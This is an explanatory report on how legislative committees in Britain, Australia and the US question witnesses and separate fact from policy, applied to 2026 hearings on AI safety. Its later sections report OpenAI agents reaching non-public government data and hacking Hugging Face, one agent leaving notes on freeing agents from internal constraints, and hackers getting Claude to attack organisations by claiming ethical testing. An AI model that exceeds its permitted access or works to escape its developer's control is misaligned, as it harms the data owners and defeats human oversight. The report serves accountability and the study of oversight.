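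Both offences depend on what the witness believed, so an honest mistake is not a crime. A misleading answer may not be perjury either if it is literally true. The film producer Samuel Bronston was testifying in his company's bankruptcy case when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company once had one. Bronston had also held a personal account, and he was convicted of perjury. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 1973 because his answer was true and the lawyer should have noticed that it did not answer the question.

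An AI executive could do the same thing without intending to deceive. If a member asks her when she first heard about a breach, she might reply that the company finished its review in August. Prosecutors can also charge people with obstructing a congressional inquiry, an offence that covers misleading statements, but proving the required improper purpose is much harder than having the member repeat the question.

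Committees of the House of Commons seldom use the oath, but deliberately misleading them is a contempt whether or not the witness is under oath. Colin Myler, the last editor of the *News of the World*, and Tom Crone, its legal manager, gave a committee false answers in 2009 about phone hacking at the newspaper. The Committee of Privileges found both men in contempt in 2016, and the House admonished them. The committee made no such finding against the newspaper's parent company, which it had also investigated. The case suggests that a committee can more easily prove what a person knew than what a company knew.

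The Australian Senate's rule is stricter. A 1988 resolution forbids witnesses to give evidence that they know to be false or misleading in a material way, or that they do not believe "on reasonable grounds" to be substantially true. A representative who repeats a colleague's figure in good faith but has no reason to trust it could therefore breach the rule. Australian committees often hear witnesses without an oath, and the chair warns them that false or misleading evidence may be a contempt.

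The rules on correcting a mistake are weaker. In US civil lawsuits, a party that discovers a material error in a written answer generally has to correct it, but Congress places no such general duty on its witnesses. House rules let witnesses make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to the transcript, so a witness who got a number wrong should send a letter for the record. In Britain, a transcript from the Joint Committee on Human Rights carries a request that witnesses send corrections within 14 days of receiving it. Such requests concern the accuracy of the transcript, and a witness can report a substantive error separately. A witness who notices a serious error and keeps quiet will find it harder to argue later that the original answer was an honest mistake.

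### When the company knows and the witness does not

Suppose a committee asks a company's strategy chief when the company's monitoring system first flagged an intrusion. He says, "I don't know," but the security team has the exact time in its logs.

If he had been the company's chosen witness in a civil lawsuit, and the intrusion had been a listed topic, the company would have failed in its duty and could face a penalty. He broke no law by giving his truthful answer to a committee of Congress, and it would not normally be a contempt in London or Canberra either. If he had read the log on the plane, the same answer would be a lie in all three places. If he had asked his staff not to show him the log, a prosecutor would have great difficulty proving that he lied. A company can therefore benefit from sending someone who knows little, without anyone having to lie.

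In 1994, the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. One of them led Brown & Williamson, whose general counsel had written in a 1963 internal memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but brought no charges. Each had testified about his personal belief, which is very hard to disprove with someone else's memo. The subcommittee would have learned more by asking what each company's research had found.

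"I don't know" is sometimes the best answer a witness can give, especially about an incident that engineers are still investigating. Members should not punish it every time, because witnesses who are afraid to say it will guess. A member can ask who does know, whether the witness spoke to that person before the hearing, and when the company will answer in writing. An Australian witness who takes a question "on notice" agrees to a written answer, though it may still be evasive.

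Facebook's appearance before the House of Commons in April 2018 shows how far a witness with a senior technical title can fall short. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, reported directly to Mark Zuckerberg, and the company had assured MPs that he could answer them with authority. He did give some useful technical evidence, including an admission that Facebook had not read all the terms and conditions of the app that collected data for Cambridge Analytica.

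But the committee's questions also covered political advertising, fake accounts and who at Facebook had known what, and when. Facebook replied in writing to the roughly 40 questions that the committee considered unanswered, and the chair, Damian Collins, complained that the replies lacked detail. The committee's count is not neutral, because it had wanted Zuckerberg to appear and was already angry with his company. Still, many of the unanswered questions concerned facts that Facebook could have looked up. A list of topics and a duty to prepare would probably have left fewer questions unanswered, although they would not have made the company more willing to explain its decisions.

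### The Sydney hearing of 6 October 2026

Eight years later, Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned three witnesses from two AI developers on the same day. The opposition had proposed the committee, and the government agreed to it in August, according to *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026). Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired the committee, which had 12 members from both houses.

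OpenAI sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer and former general counsel, after Sam Altman declined to appear. Anthropic sent Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, and Jeff Bleich, its international special envoy and a former US ambassador to Australia. All three were representatives, as the term is used here, but Orr also led technical work on the subject of the hearing.

The main subject was OpenAI's slow disclosure of the Medicare breach. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, and that OpenAI found out in August and notified the government on 10 September by email to a publicly listed address. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). By the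 time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had reached non-public data in at least five federal and state government websites.

Kwon opened with an apology. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he called the company's response "not good enough" and agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. An engineer could not have made these admissions on the company's behalf. Before the hearing, Kwon had read a statement to reporters but taken no questions, so the committee also got him to answer in public, which the press could not.

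Kwon was less convincing on why OpenAI had acted as it did. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC reports that when a member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he replied, "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", and said they wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That is plausible, but it is only his impression of what unnamed colleagues were thinking. A lawyer would object under Rule 602, and the judge would want to know who those people were and whether Kwon had spoken to them. The person who chose the address and sent the message could have told the committee first-hand why they did so.

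Kwon spoke as OpenAI's representative when he described what the company had changed, and he made claims the committee could check. He said that staff now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm went off if a model used the internet in a way it was not meant to. This had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. He also said that OpenAI now devoted a "low double-digit percentage" of its total computing power to alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. OpenAI could give the exact figure in a written answer.

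Kwon and Orr both had to say whether there had been other breaches in Australia. Kwon said OpenAI had found none beyond those already public. But the company was still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, including about 50 petabytes of data, so he could report only what it had found so far. Orr said Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, "and we have looked". The company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" of its models' activity.

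Orr's answer carried more weight because his job put him close to such a search. He was presumably also better placed to explain what the reviewers looked for, what share of all transcripts they covered, and how often their method missed a real breach. Without those details, the figure of hundreds of millions does not show how thorough the search was.

Orr had less basis for saying that Anthropic would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". He may know the company's procedure, but nobody can observe what it would have done in a case that did not arise. Members could test the claim by asking how quickly Anthropic notified the three organisations hacked by its models earlier in the year.

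Bleich dealt mostly with policy. He told the committee that Anthropic had "never tried to dictate" to Australia on copyright, and that the country had to decide whether to help set the terms on which AI develops. A diplomat is a reasonable choice for such questions, and his presence left Orr free to concentrate on safeguards. Kwon had to cover both policy and safeguards. Near the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP who had helped to propose the inquiry, asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. The committee gave OpenAI a minute of publicity when it could have asked about the missing weeks between August and 10 September.

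Even so, the hearing produced a useful commitment. Kwon and Orr both said their companies would welcome compulsory incident reporting, which will make it awkward for either to oppose it later. On 12 October the committee wrote to the prime minister with its early advice. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The letter relied on the delay between June and September, which was public before Kwon testified, so his testimony was probably not decisive.

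The committee's final report developed the proposal. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems and activities. If the government adopts the idea, a future committee could call an evaluator who had seen the logs first-hand but did not work for the company.

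## How public officials are kept to facts and away from policy

In Sydney, OpenAI's Jason Kwon had to answer questions about both facts and policy. A British or Australian civil servant could have left many of the policy questions to a minister, the politician in charge of a department. In both countries, ministers defend their department's policy to committees, while officials explain what the policy is and how the department carries it out. The United States has no ministers in Congress and no exact equivalent of this arrangement, but its executive branch also tries to control which officials answer and what they say.

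### The Osmotherly Rules

British civil servants follow the Osmotherly Rules, guidance named after Edward Osmotherly, who drafted the first edition as an official in 1980. The latest version is the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), as listed in January 2026 on the government's web page for the guidance, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010).

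The central rule is that civil servants give evidence "on behalf of their Ministers and under their directions". An official is therefore a representative witness for her minister, who is accountable to Parliament for what she tells the committee.

The Cabinet Office asks officials to keep to "questions of fact and explanation" as far as possible. They should be ready to describe a policy, the government's reasons for it, how far it has met its objectives, and how administrative factors affected the choice of policy and its implementation. They should avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies or the advice they gave. If the committee presses further, the official should reply that she has no authority to answer the question and that it is for the minister.

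A transport official can tell MPs that the government chose a new railway over more buses because it expected shorter journeys, but she should not say that she thinks buses would have been better value, or that she told the minister so.

When a committee asks for a particular official, the minister is expected to try to agree, but may suggest someone else or offer to attend instead. If the committee insists, it can order the official to attend and ask the House of Commons to enforce the order. The official would then have to appear, but would still be under the minister's instructions and could say only what the minister allowed.

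Ministers have particular reason to refuse to let an official give evidence when members are likely to ask about the official's own conduct or share of the blame. The Cabinet Office holds that committees are not disciplinary tribunals and that officials can defend themselves properly only in their department's own procedures. The minister or another senior official can give evidence instead. The danger to individual officials is a sensitive subject in Britain, where the government weapons expert David Kelly died in 2003, days after MPs questioned him in public.

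A committee can sometimes get evidence even when a minister refuses to let an official appear. In April 2026 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee was examining how Peter Mandelson had become ambassador to Washington. According to reports cited in the committee's notice for *Work of the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026), the government's vetting service had recommended against giving him security clearance. The committee wanted to hear from Ian Collard, who had been the Foreign Office's director of security at the time, but the Foreign Secretary declined to let him appear.

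The committee's chair replied with ten detailed questions in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to the Interim Permanent Under-Secretary* (2026), including whether Collard's team had felt pressure to speed up the clearance and who had been "chasing" it. Collard answered within days, but no member could ask him a follow-up question. New Statesman's *Starmer relies on fed-up but not mutinous MPs* (2026) reports that Collard corroborated the account of his former superior, Sir Olly Robbins, including what he said about pressure from the prime minister's office.

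The government wrote the Osmotherly Rules for its own staff, and Parliament has never approved them, partly because doing so would mean accepting their limits on witnesses and information. The House of Lords Constitution Committee concluded in its 2012 report, *The accountability of civil servants*, that the rules do not restrict what select committees may do. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired the Commons committee on public administration, told the Lords that the rules were "a fiction created by the executive" to keep the right people away from committees.

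In 1990 the Commons Procedure Committee also warned that asking for better rules might backfire, because a rewrite could produce guidelines that looked less restrictive but that departments then applied to the letter. As a modest remedy, the Constitution Committee proposed that the government publish future revisions in draft so that committees could comment without endorsing them. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), the government is using a similar procedure for its manual of constitutional rules and conventions, with a draft for committees in autumn 2026 and publication planned for early 2027.

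### A rule for the questioner in Australia

Paragraph 16 of the Australian Senate's Privilege Resolution 1, adopted in 1988, provides that an official of a federal or state department "shall not be asked to give opinions on matters of policy". Officials must also have a reasonable opportunity to refer questions to their superiors or to a minister.

A British official who declines a policy question at a hearing is relying on the government's instructions, which do not bind the committee. An Australian official can object under the Senate's own rules, and the chair then has to consider whether the question was in order.

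Senate chairs often explain the limits of paragraph 16 when they open a hearing. The paragraph excludes questions that ask for opinions on policy, but senators may still ask officials to explain a policy or to say when and how the government adopted it. A senator may therefore ask an official why the department chose a particular supplier, but not whether it was wise to outsource the work.

Being a public servant does not otherwise excuse a witness from answering. The Australian Senate declared in 1975 that an official cannot refuse a question solely because it concerns her departmental duties. *Resolutions and guidelines*, a chapter from a report by the Senate's privileges committee, reproduces that resolution and notes that the Senate has never modified its position.

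The Australian government also has its own guidance for officials, first issued in 1978, which is persuasive but not binding in Senate committees. The current version, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government guidelines for official witnesses before Committees* (2015), is stricter than paragraph 16 in some respects. Officials may describe a policy in a written submission, but they should not defend it or disclose the considerations behind a government decision unless these are already public or the minister agrees. After consulting the minister, they may set out the main advantages and disadvantages of several options, but may not judge the government's choice among them.

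Heads of some independent public bodies have more freedom to discuss policy. A commissioner whose statutory job is to promote good practice in a field can comment on policies in that field, as long as she doesn't take a partisan position.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also makes an exception for officials who saw the events that a committee is investigating. An official who gives a personal account need not tell her minister beforehand, and nobody may require her to clear her evidence. If the committee asks for her by name, sending a colleague instead is probably inappropriate. She should still consult senior officials if her evidence may include confidential information, so that the minister can consider whether to object.

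This is close to the opposite of the British approach. Questions about an official's personal actions give a British minister a reason to send somebody else, while in Australia the official's personal knowledge is a reason to let her attend and speak freely. The British rule protects her more from blame, but the Australian one gives the committee better evidence. Under the Australian guidelines, Collard would probably have been the natural witness.

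The same official may have to explain how a programme works and describe a meeting at which it went wrong. The department wants her to submit her explanation of the programme for the usual clearance, but not her account of the meeting. The two are harder to separate at a hearing than in a written guideline, because a senator can ask about both in one sentence. But she can at least tell the committee when she is speaking for the department and when she is describing what she saw.

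### How the American executive branch manages its witnesses

Congress has no equivalent of paragraph 16, so its members can ask federal employees what they think of a policy. The limits come mainly from the executive branch, which controls what agencies submit in writing and tries to control whom they send to testify.

A standing instruction from the Office of Management and Budget, Circular A-19, requires federal agencies to send the office their proposed testimony before it goes to Congress. The office, which is part of the president's staff, checks whether the testimony fits the president's programme and lets other agencies comment. Congress has exempted several financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve Board, as long as they state that their views are their own and not necessarily the president's.

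Clearance can change technical evidence as well as statements about policy. In 1989 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, prepared written testimony for a Senate subcommittee, and the White House budget office altered it to make his conclusions about global warming look less certain. Hansen told the senators what had happened, and the White House acknowledged the change. The subcommittee found out only because he was there in person and willing to embarrass his own government, which most witnesses would find hard to do.

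A 1912 statute protects the right of federal employees to give information to either chamber of Congress or to its committees. Departments can still choose who presents their official position, and they usually prefer to send senior people.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2000) argued for this preference in a letter to John Linder, who chaired a House subcommittee on the chamber's rules. The department said that supervisors, "rather than line attorneys and agents", should answer questions about its actions. Line attorneys are the lawyers who work on individual cases. The department reasoned that supervisors should explain the decisions Congress reviews because they make them, and that lawyers who expect to defend their judgments before politicians may stop judging cases independently.

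A few months later the department applied this policy to a House committee investigating whether the White House had complied with subpoenas for its emails. The committee wanted to interview lawyers who were working on a related civil lawsuit. The department instead sent Robert Raben, the assistant attorney general who had written the letter. In *Statement of Robert Raben* (2000), he told the committee that many of its questions concerned matters he had not been personally involved in, though he had prepared as well as he could in a few days.

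Raben gave a stronger reason in this case than the general policy on line attorneys. A criminal investigation into the same emails was under way, and a judge had agreed to postpone considering the matter while it continued. Questioning the lawyers might have shown possible defendants what prosecutors knew. But Raben also objected to questioning line attorneys about closed cases, where that danger would be much smaller.

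Congress has not accepted the department's position as binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Investigations of the Department of Justice, 1920-2007* found that committees had consistently sought and obtained testimony from line attorneys and FBI field agents over 85 years, in both open and closed cases. The department's practice is therefore best understood as an opening position in a negotiation, and a committee with a subpoena and a strong reason to question a line attorney may well obtain her testimony.

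### The argument from ministerial accountability

The British and Australian rules rest on the argument that the minister decides what the department will do and answers to the legislature for that decision. The official therefore does not have to defend it in public, so she can stay politically impartial and give the minister candid advice.

Ministers decide whether to introduce a new tax or build a railway, but they often don't decide how a department runs. Mandelson's security clearance is an example. Brecknell (2026), in *Robbins*, reports that the former head of the Foreign Office told MPs his department had not overruled the vetting service but had made its own assessment with "rigorous" independence. On that account, officials made the decision, so a minister who appeared in their place could only have repeated what they had told him.

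The House of Commons Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of select committees, argued in November 2012 that modern government had become too complex, and had delegated too much to officials and public bodies, for ministers alone to account for everything. When an inquiry concerned how a department had delivered something, the committee wanted to question the responsible official, even if she had since changed jobs. It also said the Osmotherly Rules should not affect whom a committee summoned.

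The second step, that the minister answers for the decision, depends on the minister attending and knowing what happened. In Australia, ministers commonly appeared at committee hearings on bills in the early 1990s, but they had long since stopped when the Senate's privileges committee considered the matter in 2012. About half of all bills went to committees, where officials explained them with no minister there to answer any policy questions they referred upward. The Clerk of the Senate warned that a minister's absence could leave officials "in an invidious position" on controversial subjects.

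Ministers also change jobs. The foreign secretary who kept Collard from appearing in April 2026 had not held the post during Mandelson's vetting. The committee got much of its evidence from two former heads of the department, Robbins and his predecessor, Philip Barton. New Statesman reported that Barton confirmed Robbins's claim that the Cabinet Office had not thought it necessary to vet Mandelson. The two men could describe what had happened, though they no longer represented the minister. Companies have the same problem when executives leave, and they have no minister whom a parliament can hold responsible.

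Even if a minister does answer, officials will find it hard to explain a decision without defending it. British officials are supposed to give the government's justification for a policy. An economist whose own forecast is gloomier than the government's must present the government's reasoning without saying that she finds it unconvincing. Everything she says may be true, but a committee could easily conclude that she agrees.

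Facts are hardest to separate from policy where evidence and advice overlap. Suppose a department tests a new appointment system in ten hospitals and waiting times fall by four per cent. The figure is a fact, and an official's view that four per cent is too little to justify the cost is advice. If she put both in the same memo, the department may want to withhold all of it. The Constitution Committee acknowledged that the boundary can be unclear and that government scientists had sometimes freely disclosed their scientific advice to committees. It did not suggest that this had damaged their relations with ministers.

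The committee also found that, under the rules at the time, a member of the public might obtain advice through the Freedom of Information Act that an official could not give to a select committee. The Lords recommended that committees be able to ask for policy advice they considered essential to an inquiry. The minister would decide whether to release it, using the tests in the Act, and could provide a summary or extracts. Officials would still not disclose it themselves.

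Former heads of the civil service disagreed about the confidentiality of advice to ministers. Lord Butler thought it proper to ask ministers what advice they had received, while Lord Wilson thought it improper to ask civil servants what advice they had given. These views are compatible, but Wilson also believed that confidentiality was so bound up with the rest of the system that nobody could safely remove it. The serving officials and the minister who gave evidence wanted advice to stay confidential but favoured publishing more of the evidence behind policies, which would give a committee much of what it needs for technical questions.

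The case for keeping officials impartial is strong. A British civil servant may work for a Labour minister one year and a Conservative the next. If she has praised the first minister's plan on television, the second has some reason to wonder whether she will work loyally to repeal it. Keeping her to facts also protects her from MPs who want to use her doubts against the minister.

The argument that limiting questions protects officials' candour is plausible but has less evidence behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice warned of a "chilling effect" if prosecutors believed that Congress might debate their honest opinions. It quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *United States v. Nixon* (1974) that people who expect their remarks to become public may tone them down. But the Court still ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his private conversations. Raben cited an association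 of former federal prosecutors, which predicted a "devastating" effect on morale if career prosecutors had to defend their decisions before Congress.

These predictions come from people who would rather not be questioned, or whose former colleagues would rather not be. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had been hearing from line attorneys for 85 years, so any damage should have begun to show by now. The department's letter gives no example of a case that suffered because Congress had questioned a line attorney. Some damage may have gone unseen, since nobody can easily count the frank memos that lawyers decided not to write. But keeping advice confidential also prevents a committee from telling whether a minister ignored a good warning or followed a bad one.

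### What the government conceded in 2014

The Constitution Committee recommended that ministers agree to requests for named senior officials unless there were exceptional reasons to refuse. In the 2014 edition of the Osmotherly Rules, the British government instead kept the existing presumption in favour of agreeing and the minister's right to choose somebody else.

The new text went further on former officials. The 2005 edition had described requests for evidence from retired officials as extremely rare. Under the new text, ministers should agree to a request for evidence from a former accounting officer, the official who answers for a department's spending, if there is a clear rationale for it, even if that person has retired. The department should give the witness access to the relevant papers. The Lords had wanted the same expectation to cover other former senior officials, but the government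 did not adopt this.

The wording on policy advice became more restrictive. The 2005 edition asked officials to avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies "where this is politically contentious". In 2014 the Cabinet Office dropped that condition and added "including their advice to Ministers". It also told officials not to withhold information that they would have to release under a freedom of information request, which meets part of the Lords' complaint. Even so, the Procedure Committee's earlier fear that new rules might be worse than the old ones looks reasonable.

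Parliament may return to the subject in the Liaison Committee's inquiry *Core Tasks of Select Committees*, which covers whether committees need changes to their procedures or to parliamentary privilege. The inquiry accepted written evidence until 30 November 2026. Its remit is much wider than the Osmotherly Rules, so it may not deal with them.

### Officials who answer for their own work

The government made its largest concession on big projects, such as railways and computer systems. Each has a senior responsible owner, a civil servant personally responsible for delivering it. Francis Maude, then the minister responsible for the civil service, announced that these officials would answer directly to Parliament for implementing their projects (Owusu Tutu, 2014, *SROs to give evidence at Parliamentary Select Committees under updated Osmotherly Rules*).

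The government publishes a list of the owners of its major projects, and each owner's published appointment letter states when direct accountability begins. Owners' written responsibilities cover delivery and their own actions, but not developing the policy, even if they helped develop it. A committee can therefore look up whom to invite and what that person answers for.

Unlike other officials, a senior responsible owner can also tell a committee if a minister or another official changed the project during implementation in a way that affected its cost or timetable, and what she advised about the change. Without this exception, she might have to take the blame for a delay that her minister caused. The exception also gives the minister a reason to listen to her warning, since a committee may hear about it later.

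The accounting officer, usually the department's most senior civil servant, has long answered personally to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The committee can ask whether spending was proper, followed the rules, gave value for money and was feasible.

These questions come close to policy, so accounting officers need a way to record disagreement. If an accounting officer believes a minister's proposed spending would fail one of these tests, the officer asks for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. If the minister gives it, the officer must carry it out, but the minister takes responsibility for the decision.

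In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the senior official at the Cabinet Office, asked ministers for a direction before paying a £3 million grant to Kids Company, a charity for vulnerable children, because he doubted that the grant would be good value. Ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed in August. Their letters showed who had decided and who had objected, so no committee had to question Heaton at a hearing to learn his opinion. But ministerial directions cover only spending, so an official who thinks a policy is foolish but affordable has no such procedure.

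### Three questions about a late project

Suppose a government is replacing the computer system that issues driving licences. The new system was due to open in March 2025 but opened in May 2026. The supplier's software failed its security tests, which delayed the opening by five months. The minister also added digital identity cards halfway through, which delayed it by another nine. A committee asks an official whether the project was late, why, and whether the government should have started it.

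An official in any of the three countries can say whether the system was late, but she has some choice about which target date to measure from. The system opened 14 months after the date in the original plan. If the department later moved the target to March 2026, the system opened only two months after the revised date. Both answers are factual, and a department will usually prefer the second. The committee should ask for every target date and when the department changed it.

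Why the project was late is a harder question. An ordinary British official can explain the failed tests and say that the minister added the identity cards because the government wanted to reduce fraud. If she had warned him that the cards would add nine months, she should not disclose the warning. The senior responsible owner can disclose both the effect of the minister's change and her own warning about it. But if the identity cards had been in the plan from the beginning, they would be part of the policy rather than a change during implementation, and the owner would have to be as discreet as the ordinary official.

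An Australian official can give the date of the change and explain the policy, but she needs the minister's permission to reveal his unpublished reasons. If the committee were investigating the delay as an event and she had been at the meeting where the minister announced the change, she could describe what she saw without clearing her account first. She would still have to be careful with anything confidential he said there.

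An American agency would probably send a senior official with a written statement reviewed by the budget office. A committee that wanted the project manager instead could ask for her and, if necessary, subpoena her. No rule of Congress would stop a member from asking her whether the identity cards had been a good idea, and she would have to rely on the chair's sympathy or her agency's lawyers.

In both Britain and Australia, the minister should answer whether the government should have started the project, and even a senior responsible owner should decline that question. The committee can still ask an official factual questions, such as what the original business case predicted, which risks it listed, how much the forecast cost has risen and which assumptions proved wrong. If the first plan estimated £80 million and the final bill was £210 million, members have little need for the official's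 opinion of the decision.

In Britain the Public Accounts Committee can go further and ask the accounting officer whether he considered the project feasible and good value when the department approved it, and he has to answer for his own assessment. If the minister had overruled his objections, there would be a written direction. He would still leave it to the minister to say whether the country needed new driving licences, and by May 2026 that might not be the minister who had approved them.

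## Telling technical evidence from policy in questions about AI safety decisions

The British and Australian rules for officials distinguish questions of fact from questions of policy. That distinction was already hard to draw for a delayed computer project, and it is harder for AI safety decisions because much of the important testimony is neither purely factual nor purely about policy.

In a letter to OpenAI dated 10 August 2026 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), House Democrats described a model that the company had released in February. OpenAI had designated the model high risk for cybersecurity but had not put in place certain safeguards against misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue goals its developer did not intend. According to the letter, OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework prescribed those safeguards. OpenAI left them out on the grounds that the model lacked long-range autonomy,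 roughly the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. In the same month, the company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this ability.

The statement "The model lacked long-range autonomy" was an inference, because no robust test existed, and it determined whether a written rule applied. Someone at OpenAI also had to decide what to do without such a test. A witness could repeat the statement as fact after promising to keep to facts, or refuse to discuss it after promising to stay out of policy.

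### Six kinds of question

A committee would do better sorting questions into six kinds than into two. The scheme below is this report's own, and no legislature uses it.

| Kind | Sample question | Best witness | What would count as evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events: what happened | When did the agent first reach the internet? | The engineer who ran the test or handled the incident | Giving the date of the public announcement instead |
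| Measurement: how the company measured it | Which version of the model did you test, and how many attempts did it get? | The evaluator who designed or ran the test | Saying that the testing was "extensive" |
| Inference: what the result implies | Could an amateur use this model to break into a hospital's network? | The head of the testing team, preferably alongside an outside expert | Repeating the score, or saying that nobody can be certain |
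| Threshold: whether the model or the company met a written standard | Did the model reach "High", and when did you conclude that? | A member of the group that made the determination | "We followed our framework" |
| Decision: who decided, and why | Who approved the release, and what objections had that person heard? | The accountable executive, meaning the officer with authority over the decision | "The company decided" |
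| Policy: what the law or company policy should be | Should the law require outside testing before release? | The chief executive or the head of policy | Describing what the company already does |

Technical staff can give operational technical evidence, which is testimony on what they did, measured, observed and concluded in their own field. For example, an evaluator who has spent three years testing models for hacking ability can reasonably say what an amateur could do with such a model, but she has no special standing to predict its effect on the insurance market.

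Most of the evasions in the table are true answers to a different kind of question. If a member asks whether the law should require outside testing and the witness describes the outside testers his company already hires, he has answered a question about events instead of one about policy. The member may not notice until she reads the transcript. An honest "I don't know" isn't evasion, and neither is "that isn't my area".

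### The 23 questions of 10 August

The House Democrats' letter has 23 numbered questions, many of them with several parts. The first alone has eight. Sorting each question by the main thing it asks for gives this count:

| Kind | Question numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10, 13, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 12 |
| Measurement | 8, 14 | 2 |
| Inference | 5, 12, 20, 23 | 4 |
| Threshold | 11, 21, 22 | 3 |
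| Decision | 19 | 1 |
| Policy | 7 | 1 |

Question 21 is under thresholds because it asks whether OpenAI had written procedures for reporting such incidents and followed them. Some of the other placements are debatable. Question 9, on whether OpenAI knew that the model could move to other servers, might belong under inference, since OpenAI would have had to infer this from earlier tests. Even if one or two questions were moved, events would still have many more questions than any other category.

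The members addressed the letter to Sam Altman, but technical staff could best answer 18 of the 23 questions. Those 18 cover matters such as when the agent got into Hugging Face's systems, what tools and credentials the models had, and when OpenAI could have stopped them. Only the questions on resuming training and on future commitments clearly need an executive. The choice of addressee matters little for a letter, because the company can collect answers from whoever has them. At a hearing, Altman would have had to promise to answer most of the questions later or repeat what his security team had told him.

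Thirteen of the questions (6, 7, 8, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22) also contain a part of a second kind. Question 8 asks how OpenAI monitored the agent, which is a matter of measurement. It then asks whether models under evaluation ran on a separate system without default monitoring and, if so, why. An engineer can describe the system, but whoever chose it has to explain the choice.

Question 15 asks whether any model took actions "intended to undermine" OpenAI's control over future models. The members cited a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. An engineer can produce a note and say where she found it, but she can only infer whether the agent intended anything by it, and researchers disagree about how far the word "intended" applies to a model at all. If OpenAI took a strict view of intention,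 it could truthfully answer "no" even with the note in its files. The members guarded against this by also asking OpenAI to describe every instance and what was left behind.

Question 12 similarly asks why the agent acquired the objective of hacking Hugging Face, and requests the instructions, the scoring incentives and the model's reasoning traces, which are the working notes a model generates before it acts. Traces don't always reveal what drove a model's behaviour, but with them an outside expert could at least check whether OpenAI's explanation was plausible. I think this is the best-constructed question in the letter because it asks for both a conclusion and the material needed to dispute it.

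Question 11 asks how OpenAI had classified the models under its framework, at what level, on what date and by whom. It also asks which safeguards the classification required and whether they were in place before the test began. Most of these parts are about thresholds, but "by whom" is about a decision. The parts are specific enough that replying "we followed our framework" would visibly leave most of them unanswered.

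Question 22, on the February release, is weaker. In it, the members ask what OpenAI is doing to comply with its framework "now that" its models clearly show long-range autonomy. OpenAI might not accept that they do, and it could reply by listing new safeguards without saying whether they had met the threshold. The members could instead have asked whether OpenAI now believed that its models had this ability, which test supported the answer, and which safeguards the framework therefore required.

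In question 19, the members asked whether Altman had paused training on all models or only on the prototype involved in the incident, and on what basis he had concluded that it was safe to resume. A training log can show which models were paused, but the person who decided to resume has to explain the basis for that decision, which depends on what that person meant by "safe".

Question 7 asks what OpenAI is doing to prevent a repetition and whether it commits to guardrails that "guarantee" there won't be one. A security engineer can describe the new controls but can't honestly guarantee that they will always work. An executive can make the commitment, but it would be a promise about effort, not evidence about the controls. The question also asks whether, before those guardrails exist, OpenAI will keep pursuing AI that could improve itself, which is a matter of company policy.

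The other mixed questions mostly ask for a fact and then for an explanation or a promise. Question 6 asks who had warned the company and then why its precautions were insufficient. Question 17 asks about a few accounts that models had accessed in other tests, and then whether OpenAI will publish what it knows. A company that answers a mixed question in one paragraph can answer only the easier half. OpenAI's reply, which Greg Casar called insufficient, would have been easier to judge if the parts of each question had been handled separately.

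### The House hearing of 17 December 2025

A hearing is harder to control than a letter because one witness must respond to whatever members ask. In November 2025 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify about the Chinese espionage campaign in which hackers misused Claude, but it heard Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team instead. Graham was probably the better witness for questions about events and measurement.

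In the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham began by describing the incident. A person gave Claude a target, and Claude explored the target's systems, searched for weaknesses, and tried to exploit them and extract information. The hackers had told Claude that it was carrying out ethical security tests. They attacked about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

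Graham's most memorable figure was that the hackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but people described that figure in several ways:

- In his spoken statement, it was the share of work that had previously required humans.
- In his written statement, it was the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated, while people reviewed its output and directed it.
- In the committee's letter to Amodei, it was the share of the "tactical workload".
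- LaCasse, in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, reported it as the share of the human tasks in an effective cyberattack that AI systems could automate.

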